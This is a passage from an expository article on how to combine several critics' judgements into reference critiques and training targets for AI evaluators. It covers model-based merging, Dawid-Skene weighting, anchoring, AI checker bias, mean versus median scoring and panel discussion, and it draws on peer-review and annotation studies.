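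Dropping contested answers also discards useful information. Zhilin Wang and colleagues explain that a large disagreement in the preference data suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. Disagreement that comes from subjectivity is worth recording, and if annotators missed something, the developer can show it to all of them and ask again.

The filter makes more sense for HelpSteer3's original purpose of guiding the people who edited the answers, because an editor can't follow contradictory instructions. A developer building a reference critique could instead keep the outlier's points and have someone check them. That takes much less work than checking every point, and it focuses on the critiques most likely to contain a mistake or a valid point that the others missed.

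### What merging by a model can erase

Someone also has to combine several critiques into one list. Binghai Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to do this for their HelpSteer3 test set, and one of their examples shows that information can be lost in the process.

A user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer suggests the user means Geoffrey Howe, and the other says there was no well-known Geoffrey Hurd at the time. Neither mentions Douglas Hurd, who served in Thatcher's cabinet. One annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded the remark as extraneous.

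GPT-5 then evaluated the same pair of answers and gave four reasons. The second reason criticised the first answer for turning to Howe and overlooking Douglas Hurd. It matched nothing on the list because the merging step had removed the only human remark that could have supported it. The test measures recall, so the unmatched reason did not lower the score. Under average precision, which the same team uses as a training reward, it would have lowered the score for the four reasons from 1 to 0.81.

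GPT-5 also had instructions to ignore conflicting remarks, which is a poor way to handle factual disputes. In the same example, the annotators disagreed on whether the first answer had corrected the user's mistake about the name. Reading the answer would have settled this, but GPT-5 dropped one of the remarks because it conflicted with another.

For the creative-writing set, Gemini 3 Flash combined the three annotators' notes and discarded some remarks as too general, including that a film review "flows naturally" and that the language of a science article was "smooth and fluent". Those remarks are vague, but flow is a large part of what makes writing good. A test built from the remaining notes will favour evaluators that look for easy-to-identify faults, such as a wrong journal name. Asking the annotator which passage flowed well would have kept the judgement and made it specific.

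Binghai Wang and colleagues inspected 93 of the HelpSteer3 lists and found that they faithfully reflected the critiques. But a list can be accurate in every point it includes and still omit an important one. GPT-5 also had to output the remarks it ignored and its reasons, so a person could review a sample of them. A developer should also record how many critics made each point, since a merged list doesn't otherwise show this.

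### Checking points one at a time

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used existing disputes among reviewers and authors to check whether reviewers' points were valid. It pooled the reviews of 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. A language model identified points that a paper's authors or another reviewer had disputed, then used the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the discussion, to decide which side was right. Of about 115,900 distinct points, 108,600 were kept.

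The main advantage of this rule is that a point doesn't need support from a second reviewer. However, a false point stays in if nobody disputes it, and authors have an interest in disputing true ones. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-review is only a coarse guide to who was right. They kept the longest correct version when several reviewers made the same point, reasoning that it usually has the fullest justification, but this could favour wordy critics.

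Even when all the reviewers' points are combined, gaps remain. Deng and colleagues sorted points into 23 categories and found that one reviewer covered 5.1 of them on average, while all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. They also found that AI reviewers' points scored systematically lower in categories where the human reviewers had written nothing. Their benchmark therefore skips those categories, so an evaluator neither loses nor gains marks for raising a subject that the human reviewers ignored.

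PeerReview Bench, from Kim and colleagues, gives an AI reviewer credit for good points that no human made. Only the recall score depends on a list of good human points. For precision, an AI checker judges whether each of the AI reviewer's points is correct, significant and well supported.

| AI reviewer | Maximum points allowed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
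| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5 | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |

With the higher limit, GPT-5.4 made about twice as many points (7.4 per paper instead of 3.6), and both scores rose. If precision had required matching a human point, the extra points that no human had made would have counted as errors.

Kim and colleagues say that both expert raters approved the human points on the list. But only 27 of the 82 papers in their study had two raters, so for most papers the list depends on one scientist's opinion. The lists average ten points and range from one to 36. Four papers were dropped because none of their human points met all three standards.

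When several reviewers make the same point, the benchmark keeps every copy. Kim and colleagues argue that such agreement is a sign that the point is important, but it can also be a sign that the fault is easy to spot. In the rice example, the critics mention true points 12 times. An evaluator that found only the two most popular faults would score 7/12, or 58%, with duplicates and 33% without them. One that found only the three faults mentioned once each would score 25% with duplicates and 50% without them. Keeping one copy of each point and rating its severity separately would avoid confusing importance with popularity.

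### Weighting checkers by their accuracy

Human checkers differ too. Some approve nearly everything, while others reject a valid point because of loose wording. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Researchers normally use it for labels, and a checker's answer to "Is this point true?" is a label with two values.

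*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* sets out the two calculations that the method alternates between. The 2026 paper covers any number of labels, but the version for true and false points is simple:

1. Start with a rough probability that each point is true, such as the share of checkers who accepted it.
2. Estimate how often each checker accepts true points and how often each accepts false ones, using the current probabilities.
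3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each point is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, assuming that checkers make their errors independently:

odds that a point is true = odds before any votes × (chance of the first checker's vote if the point is true / chance if it is false) × (the same ratio for each other checker)

Suppose three in four points are true, so the starting odds that a point is true are 3 to 1. Two lenient checkers each accept 95% of true points and 80% of false ones. A stricter checker accepts 90% of true points and 10% of false ones. If both lenient checkers accept a point and the stricter one rejects it, the odds become 3 × (0.95 / 0.80)² × (0.10 / 0.90), or 0.47. A majority vote would keep the point, but the probability that it is true is 32%.

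*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with a majority vote in a simulation with twelve artificial annotators, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.2% of the right answers and the majority vote recovered 81.2%. With five labels, the figures were 94.4% and 87.3%. Replacing the adversarial annotators with mediocre ones cut the advantage to about three points. The method also beat the majority vote when annotators missed true positives more often than they raised false ones, as critics do.

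The independence assumption is the main weakness. If most checkers wrongly believe that cooked rice should never go in the fridge, the method will treat their answer as correct and lower its accuracy estimates for those who disagree. *VGGSounder* (2025), which used the method to label what people can see or hear in videos, reduces this danger with a trusted subset. Five annotators labelled each item in the subset. The developers fixed those answers in advance and used them to set each annotator's initial error rates. For critiques, the trusted subset could be points that experts have investigated thoroughly.

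The method also needs many votes from each person. Someone who checks 35 points, of which 10% are false, will see only three or four false ones, which is too few to estimate how often that person accepts false points.

Asking people about each point is safer than treating a critic's silence on it as a vote against it. The method can learn that silence means little, but the data would contain no record of faults that every critic missed, so the critics would look more thorough than they are.

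### Showing critics one another's points

A second critic can edit the first one's critique instead of voting on separate points. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators, who normally mark each error in a translation and grade it as major or minor. In a second round, the translators received text with errors already marked and could delete, change or add marks. The researchers didn't tell them whether the marks came from their own first attempt, another translator or an AI system.

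The table gives the results as percentages of the original marks, for Chinese–English and then English–German.

| Who made the original marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 11% / 10% | 8% / 6% | 81% / 83% | 30% / 41% |
| Another translator | 25% / 21% | 13% / 12% | 62% / 67% | 59% / 55% |
| An AI system | 29% / 25% | 23% / 28% | 48% / 48% | 174% / 202% |

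Translators kept or adjusted at least three-quarters of their colleagues' marks, and found many more errors even in text they had already checked. This is good evidence that people often leave out faults because they missed them, rather than because they disagree that they are faults.

Separate groups of translators also agreed more often after editing. After one round, they agreed on how two translations compared about 53% of the time for Chinese–English and 57% for English–German. After both groups had edited earlier marks, they agreed about 57% and 65% of the time. The groups shared no members and didn't see each other's marks, so they weren't simply copying the same draft.

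The risk is anchoring, where people accept what is already on the page. To measure it, Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document per language pair. The translators deleted 82% of them in Chinese–English and 71% in English–German, but left 13% and 25% unchanged. A few translators accounted for many of the false errors that were kept. One kept 79%, while the median translator kept 9% in one language pair and 14% in the other. A developer could therefore plant false points to find the people who approve everything. The false errors in this study were randomly chosen words with random labels, so a plausible false criticism would probably be accepted more often.

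Anchoring can also hide omissions, which are harder to test for because reviewers have no text to reject. For *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 drafted reference critiques, which human experts then reviewed and revised. GPT-4 also scored critiques against those references, which counted as 8 out of 10. Its own critiques of single answers scored 7.84, while the next best model in the main comparison scored 6.03. GPT-4 may simply have been the best critic at the time, but a fault it tended to miss could have gone unnoticed in the draft, the experts' revision and the scoring.

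A safer procedure is to have each person write a critique before seeing anyone else's, then show them the pooled points and ask which are true. The developer keeps a record of what each person noticed independently and learns whether they reject the points they left out. This takes more of the annotators' time, so it may make most sense for test sets.

### Who checks the checker

An AI checker is much cheaper, but its errors can favour some critics. On PeerReview Bench, the checker approved far more of some models' points than the scientists in the main study had.

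| AI reviewer | Good points according to scientists | Good points according to the AI checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark leaves out four of the study's papers, but the omission can't explain gaps of more than 20 points. The scientists put the three models within ten points of one another, while the checker put them 36 points apart. A model's precision on the benchmark may therefore depend partly on how well its style suits the checker.

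Kim and colleagues' analysis of the checker's errors supports this. The checker wrongly rejected 41 correct points, 29 of them from human reviewers, and accepted 13 incorrect points, 10 of them from AI reviewers. It tended to favour technical detail and penalise informal wording. For example, one human reviewer complained that a paper's text didn't refer to several of its figures. The checker rejected the complaint because the text cited every figure somewhere, but both scientists accepted it because the reviewer meant that the paper didn't properly discuss those figures.

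The checker's earlier judgements also influenced its later ones, because it assessed all the points about a paper in one conversation. For one paper, some of a human reviewer's points seemed to be about a different manuscript. After identifying these, the checker also rejected that reviewer's relevant points. Kim and colleagues suggest judging each point independently.

Another of their analyses applied such a check to human critiques of 53 papers. Three reviewers together made an average of 25.8 points per paper, of which 11.2 were good, meaning they met all three of the scientists' standards. After GPT-5.4 filtered them, 11.8 points remained, of which 6.5 were good. The filter therefore kept 58% of the good points and 36% of the others. It removed a larger share of the good points that only one reviewer had made, which pooling is meant to preserve. These fell from 3.9 to 1.9 per paper.

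With pass rates like those, the check in the rice example would have a precision of 83% and a recall of 58%. Precision would be slightly higher than if the developer kept every point, but the check would discard 42% of the true points. Judging only whether a point is true should be easier than the filter's task, since the filter could also reject a true point for being minor. But if the critics are careful and most of their points are true, a developer with a mediocre checker may do better by keeping every point.

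A developer can test a checker by having two experts judge a random sample of the points it checked, without telling them what it decided. The sample has to include rejected points, because reviewing only accepted ones would reveal false points the checker accepted but not true points it rejected.

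## Combining severity and verdicts when critics hold different standards

A validity check can settle which criticisms are true, but not how much each one should count. Two scientists in the *Nature*-family study often accepted the same criticism but rated its significance differently. A developer still has to turn several people's judgements into a training signal for the evaluator, even when they agree on the facts.

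Suppose a user asks an AI model to fix a broken spreadsheet formula, and three answers all fix it. Six critics agree on what each answer contains and score it out of 10. Three of the critics want a quick fix, and the other three want to understand what went wrong.

| Answer | Critics who want a quick fix | Critics who want to learn | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula alone | 9, 9, 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 6 |
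| The formula and a short explanation | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| A full tutorial | 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 6 |

All three answers have a mean score of 6, so an evaluator trained on the means would treat them as equally good. But every critic has a clear favourite, and none of them gave the first or third answer a 6.

### Harshness and values

A seventh critic also wants a quick fix but marks harshly, giving the answers 7, 4 and 1. This critic's average is 4, while everyone else's is 6. Adding two points to each score gives 9, 6 and 3, the same scores the other quick-fix critics gave. This adjustment, called calibration, works because the harsh critic ranks the answers in the same order and with the same gaps as the rest of the camp. Calibration can't reconcile the two camps, because the original six critics already have the same average.

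Hesselberg and colleagues borrow names for these differences from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is a judge's general harshness or generosity. Pattern noise is a judge's reaction to particular kinds of case, such as being harder than colleagues on quantitative proposals. Occasion noise is the difference between one person's judgements on different days. Calling pattern differences "noise" implies that they are errors, but the critics who want to learn aren't making an error when their pattern of judgement differs from the other camp's.

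Before correcting for an annotator's harshness, a developer needs to know that the annotator's low average comes from harshness and not from having received bad answers. Having everyone score the same set of answers solves this if the set is large enough. If one person's scores typically vary by 1.5 points around their usual level, the developer can estimate that level to within about 0.3 points from 20 shared answers, but only to within about 0.7 from five. When annotators' real differences in harshness are smaller than the error in these estimates, the correction can add more error than it removes. General harshness accounted for very little of the disagreement at the Norwegian funders, so the correction is worth trying but unlikely to solve the problem.

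### Schools of thought among essay readers

The two camps in the example are invented, but researchers have found something like them among people who mark essays. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They received no common standard, because the aim was to find out how people grade without one.

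The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, close to the reliability of a single journal review. No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine. With 53 readers, a standard deviation of only about one and a half grades is enough to produce a spread that wide.

The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found a substantial core of agreement about which papers were good, plus five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences in standards. According to Haswell's *Paul B. Diederich?* (2014), the five factors were ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour.

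The schools didn't simply follow the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. Sorting annotators by occupation might therefore miss the groups that share a standard, so a developer would do better to identify those groups from the ratings.

But more than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader, so the schools explain only part of the disagreement. Factor analysis can also find groups that aren't there. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found three weak groups among 20 readers of 38 essays and warned that these might be due to chance. Two readers with nothing in common will often show a correlation of 0.16 in either direction with 38 essays, but only about 0.06 with the later study's 300, which makes its groups more believable. Anyone looking for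 groups of annotators should find them in one half of the data and check that they reappear in the other.

Later scholars of writing assessment criticised the 1961 study for reducing the judgement of writing to a few categories. Haswell, once one of those critics, argues that Diederich meant the scale he built from it to give teachers a common vocabulary for settling their differences, not to give a paper a single score. Annotators who disagree about an essay's grade could use such categories in the same way, to find out whether one is marking its ideas and the other its spelling.

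### Mean or median

Developers often choose between the mean and the median of critics' scores without noticing, because the choice follows from the loss function they use to train the evaluator. A model learns to predict the mean if it is trained to minimise squared error, and the median if it is trained to minimise absolute error.

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying scores are, so a careless annotator who gives a 1 by mistake has little effect on it. But when critics fall into two camps, the median reflects only the larger camp's judgment. If a fourth critic who wants a quick fix joins the original six, the median score for the formula alone is 9. If the new critic is instead a fourth who wants to learn, it is 3. The mean would be 6.4 in the first case and 5.6 in the second.

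The median can also fail to reflect improvements that most people would want counted. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) compares a paper that four reviewers score 8, 8, 3 and 8 with one they score 8, 8, 9 and 8. Both have a median of 8, although every reviewer scores the second paper at least as high as the first. The means are 6.75 and 8.25.

Reviewers can manipulate the mean by misreporting their scores. Suppose one reviewer thinks a paper deserves a 1 and another thinks it deserves a 0. The mean is 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise it to 1 by reporting a 2. Barceló and colleagues prove that reviewers can sometimes gain by misreporting under any method that changes smoothly with the scores, returns the shared score when everyone agrees, and always ranks a paper higher when none of its scores are worse and at least one is better.

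Scientists reviewing a rival's paper may have reason to exaggerate, but paid annotators usually have no stake in which answer wins. If careless annotators are rare, the mean's sensitivity to every score is therefore probably more useful to a developer than the median's protection against extreme ones. Neither the mean nor the median helps with the spreadsheet answers, where the problem is having only one number.

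### One mapping from criteria to verdict

If critics agree on the facts but weigh them differently, an organiser can try to impose one set of weights. The organisers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, wrote such a rule by hand. They wanted exciting but imperfect papers, so they told reviewers to recommend strong acceptance for any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and didn't score 1 on any. But a clearly written, dull paper would also have qualified. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

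*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) proposes learning from the reviews themselves how to combine criteria scores into a verdict. Each review scores a paper on several criteria, such as originality and technical quality, and gives an overall verdict. The method finds the single mapping from criteria scores to verdicts that fits everyone's reviews as closely as possible. The only restriction is that a paper whose scores are at least as high as another's on every criterion can't get a lower verdict. Each reviewer's verdict is then replaced with the one the mapping gives for that reviewer's criteria scores.

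What counts as a close fit depends on the loss function, which adds up the gaps between the reviewers' verdicts and the mapping's. The researchers considered this family:

loss = { Σ over reviewers [ Σ over that reviewer's papers |verdict − mapping's verdict|^p ]^(q/p) }^(1/q)

A higher p makes one large gap count for more than several small ones within a reviewer's papers. A higher q does the same across reviewers, which favors mappings that leave no single reviewer very unhappy.

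No correct verdicts exist to test the options against, so the researchers asked which values of p and q satisfy three requirements:

- If all reviewers give a paper the same verdict, the mapping should too.
- If one paper's verdicts, in order from best to worst, are at least as high as another's throughout, the mapping shouldn't rank it lower.
- No reviewer should be able to pull the result closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

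Only p = q = 1, which means adding up the absolute gaps, meets all three requirements. Some reasonable-looking alternatives fail badly. For example, with p = 2 and q = 1, a paper with verdicts of 2, 0 and 0 can score 0.25 while a paper with verdicts of 1, 0 and 0 scores 0.30, so the paper with the better verdicts gets the lower score.

When everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criteria scores, the winning method gives each paper its median verdict, or the lower of the two middle verdicts if the number of reviewers is even. It therefore has the median's weaknesses. Barceló and colleagues also show that its protection against misreporting disappears once reviewers give the same paper different criteria scores, as they do in practice. A reviewer can then sometimes change the result substantially with an arbitrarily small lie.

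Noothigattu and colleagues tried the method on 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. On average, the mapping's verdict was about half a point from the reviewer's own on a ten-point scale. When they used it to pick 649 papers, the number the conference had accepted, 79.2% of the picks matched the conference's, so about 135 accepted papers would have been rejected. They believe their selection is better because it represents the community's opinion. That is an argument about who should decide, and the data don't show that the 135 replacements were better papers.

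The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because a mapping with so few restrictions can fit many patterns of data, and reviewers may choose criteria scores to suit a verdict they have already reached. Pina and colleagues concluded that roughly this second thing happened with Marie Curie proposals, where the criteria scores generally reflected the reviewers' overall scores. If annotators do the same, a learned mapping mostly recovers the verdict they started with.

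The organisers of AAAI 2022 used the method more modestly, to flag reviews whose verdicts were out of line with their criteria scores. A developer could do the same with annotators and ask them to explain the mismatch. A common mapping is a suitable training target for a company that wants one house style. It doesn't suit the spreadsheet answers, because the two camps don't share a mapping and the method would learn the larger camp's.

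### Keeping the spread or modelling the groups

An evaluator can also learn to predict the whole spread of scores. For the formula alone, the target would be a 50% chance of a 9 and a 50% chance of a 3. The usual loss function for this is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ (share of critics who gave the score × log of the predicted share)

Cross-entropy loss is smallest when the predicted shares equal the real ones. If critics split evenly between two scores, predicting 50% for each score gives a loss of 0.69, and predicting 90% and 10% gives 1.20.

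The shares for any one answer are unreliable when few annotators scored it. If the population divides evenly into two camps, three randomly chosen annotators will all come from the same camp a quarter of the time, and the answer will look uncontroversial. These chance agreements average out over many similar answers if the developer trains on every individual score. Dropping the answers on which annotators disagreed prevents this, because mostly chance agreements remain.

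A bigger problem is that careless marking and different values can produce the same spread of scores. Most of the variation among the essay readers was random or personal, so a model that predicted their spread would mostly have learned how much readers' scores vary. Having the same people score the same work again helps separate the two causes, because a difference in values should persist.

An evaluator can also model the groups separately, learning one standard for people who want a quick fix and another for people who want to learn, and giving a verdict for each. This averages out random variation within each group but keeps the difference between them. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning different mappings for different parts of a research community, such as theoretical and applied researchers, but say that doing so efficiently is an open problem.

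It also needs many judgements per person. Of the 1,725 IJCAI reviewers, 238 reviewed only one paper and hardly any reviewed more than eight, so the researchers didn't try to learn each reviewer's mapping. In a dataset with thousands of annotators, such as HelpSteer3, most pairs of annotators will have judged few of the same answers. Asking annotators directly what they were looking for, or telling each of them which kind of user to judge for, would take fewer judgements.

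When testing an evaluator, a developer can accept any verdict that a sizeable camp of critics holds, so the evaluator doesn't lose marks for preferring the tutorial to the bare formula, or the reverse. But when critics are evenly divided on a pair, any verdict counts as right, so the pair raises the score without testing anything. An evaluator could also side with one camp on one pair and the other camp on the next, and pass both without following either camp's standard consistently. It is better to score the evaluator against each camp separately.

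### What discussion changes

A developer could ask the critics to discuss their judgements instead of combining them with a formula. Grant agencies do this routinely, with disappointing results. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers into four mock panels that followed the procedures of the US National Institutes of Health and drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. Three reviewers in a panel scored each application from 1 (best) to 9, and the panel then discussed the half with the best scores.

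| Krippendorff's alpha | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Between members of the same panel | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | −0.052 |

Members of the same panel agreed far more after talking, but different panels' scores for the same application agreed no better than chance. Part of the rise within panels comes from the procedure, because members who hadn't reviewed an application were expected to score it within the range its three reviewers announced, or to say openly that they were departing from it. But agreement also rose among the three reviewers alone, to an alpha of 0.553.

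Pier and colleagues conclude that discussion made different panels agree less, but their data don't establish this. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores rose from 0.71 to 1.31 points after discussion. However, the 0.71 figure leaves out any panel that had scored the application too poorly to discuss it. With those panels' initial scores included, the gap was already 1.31 before discussion, although this figure covers more panels than the post-discussion one, so the two aren't quite comparable. It is safer to conclude that discussion didn't bring the panels closer together. An earlier Finnish experiment, which Pier and colleagues describe, randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, gave both the same 65 applications, and similarly found that discussion didn't improve reliability.

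A simple model shows how agreement can rise while reliability doesn't. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and each reviewer's error has a variance of 2. The average of three independent reviewers then has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 2/3), or 0.60. Three things could happen when they meet:

| What happens in the meeting | Agreement within the panel | Reliability of the panel's score |
|---|---|---|
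| Everyone moves to the average | Perfect | 0.60 |
| Everyone moves to the most forceful member's score | Perfect | 0.33 |
| The facts that come out halve everyone's error variance, then all move to the average | Perfect | 0.75 |

Someone who watched only one panel couldn't tell these outcomes apart. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly warn that deference and anchoring can bring scores closer together without adding information. Only a second panel or an outside check on the facts can show whether the agreement is informative.

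In two of the mock panels, the same application had an average score of 3.0 before discussion. In one panel, the average stayed at 3.0. In the other, all three reviewers had announced a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious concerns. All three promptly changed their scores to 5. The chair may have been right, but the remark was about what a 4 means, and the reviewers in the first panel never heard it.

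Consensus meetings often produce nearly the same score as averaging the reviewers' independent scores. Among the Marie Curie proposals, the consensus score had a correlation of 0.957 with that average, and the correlation was still 0.913 when one reviewer had clearly disagreed with the other two. The two scores differed by ten or more points out of 100 for only 1.5% of proposals.

Small changes in scores can still matter near a cut-off. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. If a funder accepts a fifth of proposals and equal numbers move up and down, discussion replaces a quarter to a third of the winners. The changes don't always cancel out, either. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion* found that scores often got worse after panels talked,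 so annotators who discuss answers may end up harsher than those who don't.

The best argument for discussion is that it can expose factual mistakes. One NeurIPS committee found an incorrect proof that the other had missed, and the second committee would not have learned of it from averaged scores. In one of the mock panels, a reviewer improved a score from 5 to 3 after hearing a colleague describe the application's strengths, and admitted to having been too harsh. The reviewer may have been deferring to the colleague, but may also have learned of strengths they had overlooked.

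Developers can get most of this benefit without asking annotators to agree. Once annotators have checked the pooled points from their separate critiques, they can score the answer again in private and give a reason for any change. Noticing for the first time that the formula fails on empty cells is a good reason to change a score, but learning that everyone else gave the answer a 6 is not.

### Choosing whose standard counts

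An evaluator sometimes has to produce one verdict. If its judgement becomes the reward for training another model, each answer needs a single number, so a developer who keeps the spread of scores must still decide how to combine them. The developer should choose the weights openly. If the annotators divide evenly but 80% of users want a quick fix, the formula alone should score 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3, or 7.8, and the tutorial 4.2. The plain mean of 6 also uses weights, but they depend on who happened to take the annotation job.

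Even with good weights, a model that learns from the weighted average of 7.8 will give nearly everyone the bare formula, including the fifth of users who would score it 3. When the user's wishes are known or can be guessed, it is better to give the evaluator that information and have it apply the matching group's standard.

A spread is more useful when a person will act on the result, or when the developer wants to know which answers are contested. *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias*, by Heyard, Ott and colleagues, describes a Swiss National Science Foundation method for ranking proposals that accounts for uncertainty in the ratings when deciding what to fund. An evaluator could similarly pass answers with a wide spread to a person and judge the rest itself.

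Not every difference in severity should be handled this way. Users' preferences should settle whether an answer needs an explanation, because that depends on who is asking. But how serious a fault it is to advise leaving cooked rice out overnight depends on how likely the advice is to make someone ill, so annotators who don't mind the risk shouldn't have their scores counted in proportion to their numbers. Someone at the company has to decide which questions users should settle and which experts should, because taking the mean or median of annotators' scores can't determine that.
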